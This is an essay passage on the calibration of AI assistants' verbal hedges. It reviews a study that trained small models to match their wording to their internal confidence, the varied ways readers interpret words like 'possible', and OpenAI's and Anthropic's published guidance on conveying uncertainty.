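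Eikema and colleagues tested three small open models, scoring how well each model's wording matched its internal confidence. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0.5 is the score expected if the two were unrelated. The models began at 0.52 or 0.53. Asking them to express uncertainty raised their scores only to between 0.55 and 0.59, while training raised them to between 0.71 and 0.79. The largest model scored almost as well on two other sets of questions, which is encouraging because ordinary models' hedges tend to reflect different levels of confidence on different kinds of question. Training slightly reduced the largest model's accuracy on the original set, from 23.6 to 21.9 percent.

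In this evaluation, GPT-5 rather than human readers judged how confident each answer sounded, using a prompt with examples based on the hedge table. Its judgments closely matched the researchers' own ratings of 100 answers, but those ratings also followed published averages. In another test, the researchers trained a model on different hedges, such as "maybe" for 40 to 55 percent, and changed the examples in GPT-5's prompt to match. The score was 0.80, slightly higher than before. The scores therefore show that a model can learn to follow a table, as judged by a reader who, unlike users, has seen that table.

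Some of the resulting sentences could mislead even a reader who takes every hedge to mean exactly what the table says. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the largest model replied that it was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley. Elsley was one of the model's several conflicting guesses, but a user could easily think it had evidence against him. Such replies were common on the original set of questions, where 54 percent of this model's answers used "impossible" or "almost impossible". A reply like "My best guess is Bryan Elsley, but it's probably wrong" would convey much the same probability and show that the model was guessing.

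The method also never checks whether an answer is right. If a model repeats the same mistake all ten times, the method trains it to label the mistake "certain". Eikema and colleagues acknowledge this and leave accuracy to the rest of the model's training. Their approach could still help users tell right answers from wrong ones, as matched wording did in Steyvers and colleagues' data, if the model's confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

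### Why an average can't fit everyone

A table of averages can remove the bias in a group's readings, but it leaves the differences between readers. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 percent, with an average of 42. Suppose a model trained with the table above says "possible" when its confidence is 47 percent, and those answers are right 47 percent of the time. A reader who takes the word to mean 17 percent underestimates the chance that an answer is right by 30 points, and one who takes it to mean 89 percent overestimates it by 42.

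Ulmer and colleagues therefore want assistants to adapt their hedges to each user. Eikema and colleagues suggest a way to do this. They also trained a version of the largest model to predict its confidence as a number, and this version scored slightly higher than the ones that used words. Software could use the number to choose the phrase that a particular user associates with it. The software would first have to learn how the user interprets such phrases, perhaps by asking about a dozen of them, and the answers would be noisy. Eikema and colleagues leave this kind of adaptation for future work.

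Personal hedges, worded to suit each reader, would be understood more accurately, but readers would no longer share a vocabulary. Two colleagues who asked the same question might see "probably" and "almost certainly" beside the same answer, and each would understand their own phrase correctly. If one forwarded the answer to the other, the recipient would misread the hedge. A number beside the phrase would prevent this, although the phrase might then add little.

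### Helping users interpret confidence

People can also learn to read confidence better, but training does not always work. Wintle and colleagues cite a study in which weather forecasters who had learned to associate particular numbers with particular phrases still varied as much as other people when the context changed. In Wintle and colleagues' own experiment, people who were better with numbers followed the definitions more closely, but the correlation was only 0.25.

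A more modest approach is to explain what a confidence figure measures. For example, a company could replace "85% confident" with "About 85 in 100 answers like this one turn out to be right." This wording would rule out most of the readings in Warren and colleagues' interviews, including the idea that the assistant has already checked its answer. It would also commit the company to a claim that outsiders could test. But the company would need to define "answers like this one", since accuracy can vary by subject. Warren and colleagues' experiment included no such label, so it doesn't show whether the explanation would change how people read the number.

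The claim itself also needs to be clear. Budescu and colleagues found that people gave "likely" a higher number in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a 4-metre rise in sea level. They suggest that the vagueness of the first event may have affected how people read the word, though the sentences also differed in other ways. An assistant that says "This is likely to help" leaves more room for disagreement than one that says "This is likely to lower your bill by at least £10 a month."

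A long reply needs more than one confidence figure if some of its claims are much more reliable than others. Marking the doubtful claims would show users where to start checking, but users may then trust whatever is unmarked, as they may when only some answers carry warnings. Marking also has to pick out the right claims, and in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle experiment the model's own uncertainty was a poor guide to which claims to mark.

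Eikema and colleagues' procedure could in principle hedge each claim in a long reply separately, but they skipped the step that splits answers into claims because at least 98 percent of their training answers contained only one. They acknowledge that the method still needs testing on longer text. Another proposal is to show people the case for and against an answer. In a small experiment by Palod and colleagues, this helped people no more than the model's reasoning text did.

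Feedback is the best-supported form of help, at least in the laboratory, where Li and Steyvers's participants learned to correct for an overconfident AI. A company could give everyday users a summary of past results, such as "Of the last 100 tax answers marked 'likely', 65 were right." With 100 answers, the true rate could easily be 9 points higher or lower, and the company would have to restart the record whenever the model changed. It would also need a fair way to decide which answers were right. If it counted as wrong only the answers that users complained about, the record would greatly overstate the AI's accuracy.

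Reading a summary may not have the same effect as experiencing the mistakes. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning people to see a confidence label alone, the label with an explanation, or the label with a record of past accuracy. They would need to ask everyone what the label meant, to see whether interpretations had become more alike, and record which right and wrong answers people accepted, to see whether they had become better at deciding what to trust.

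### What developers ask of their assistants

In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which describes how its assistants should behave, OpenAI asks them to mention uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does. OpenAI ranks a confident right answer as best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, worst, a confident wrong answer. An assistant that hedged everything would avoid the worst result but never achieve the best one. To do well, it has to hedge mainly on wrong answers, which requires discrimination, the ability to tell answers that are likely right from those that are likely wrong.

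In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. The second request resembles what Eikema and colleagues trained their models to do and has the same weakness, so calibration is the stricter standard.

In the constitution, Anthropic also says it wants the reasoning Claude produces before an answer to reflect the real reasons for its behaviour, and wants Claude to tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why. A user who gets such a reply knows to look elsewhere, but may not know whether Claude was following a rule or lacked a tool.

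Neither company assigns probabilities to particular phrases in these documents. Two assistants could both follow their instructions and use "likely" for quite different chances of being right, and users would have no official definition to hold either to. ODNI's practical reason for being more specific is that a judgment must have a clear meaning before anyone can assess its accuracy. If a company published the range it intended for "likely", outsiders could collect answers containing the word and check how many were right.
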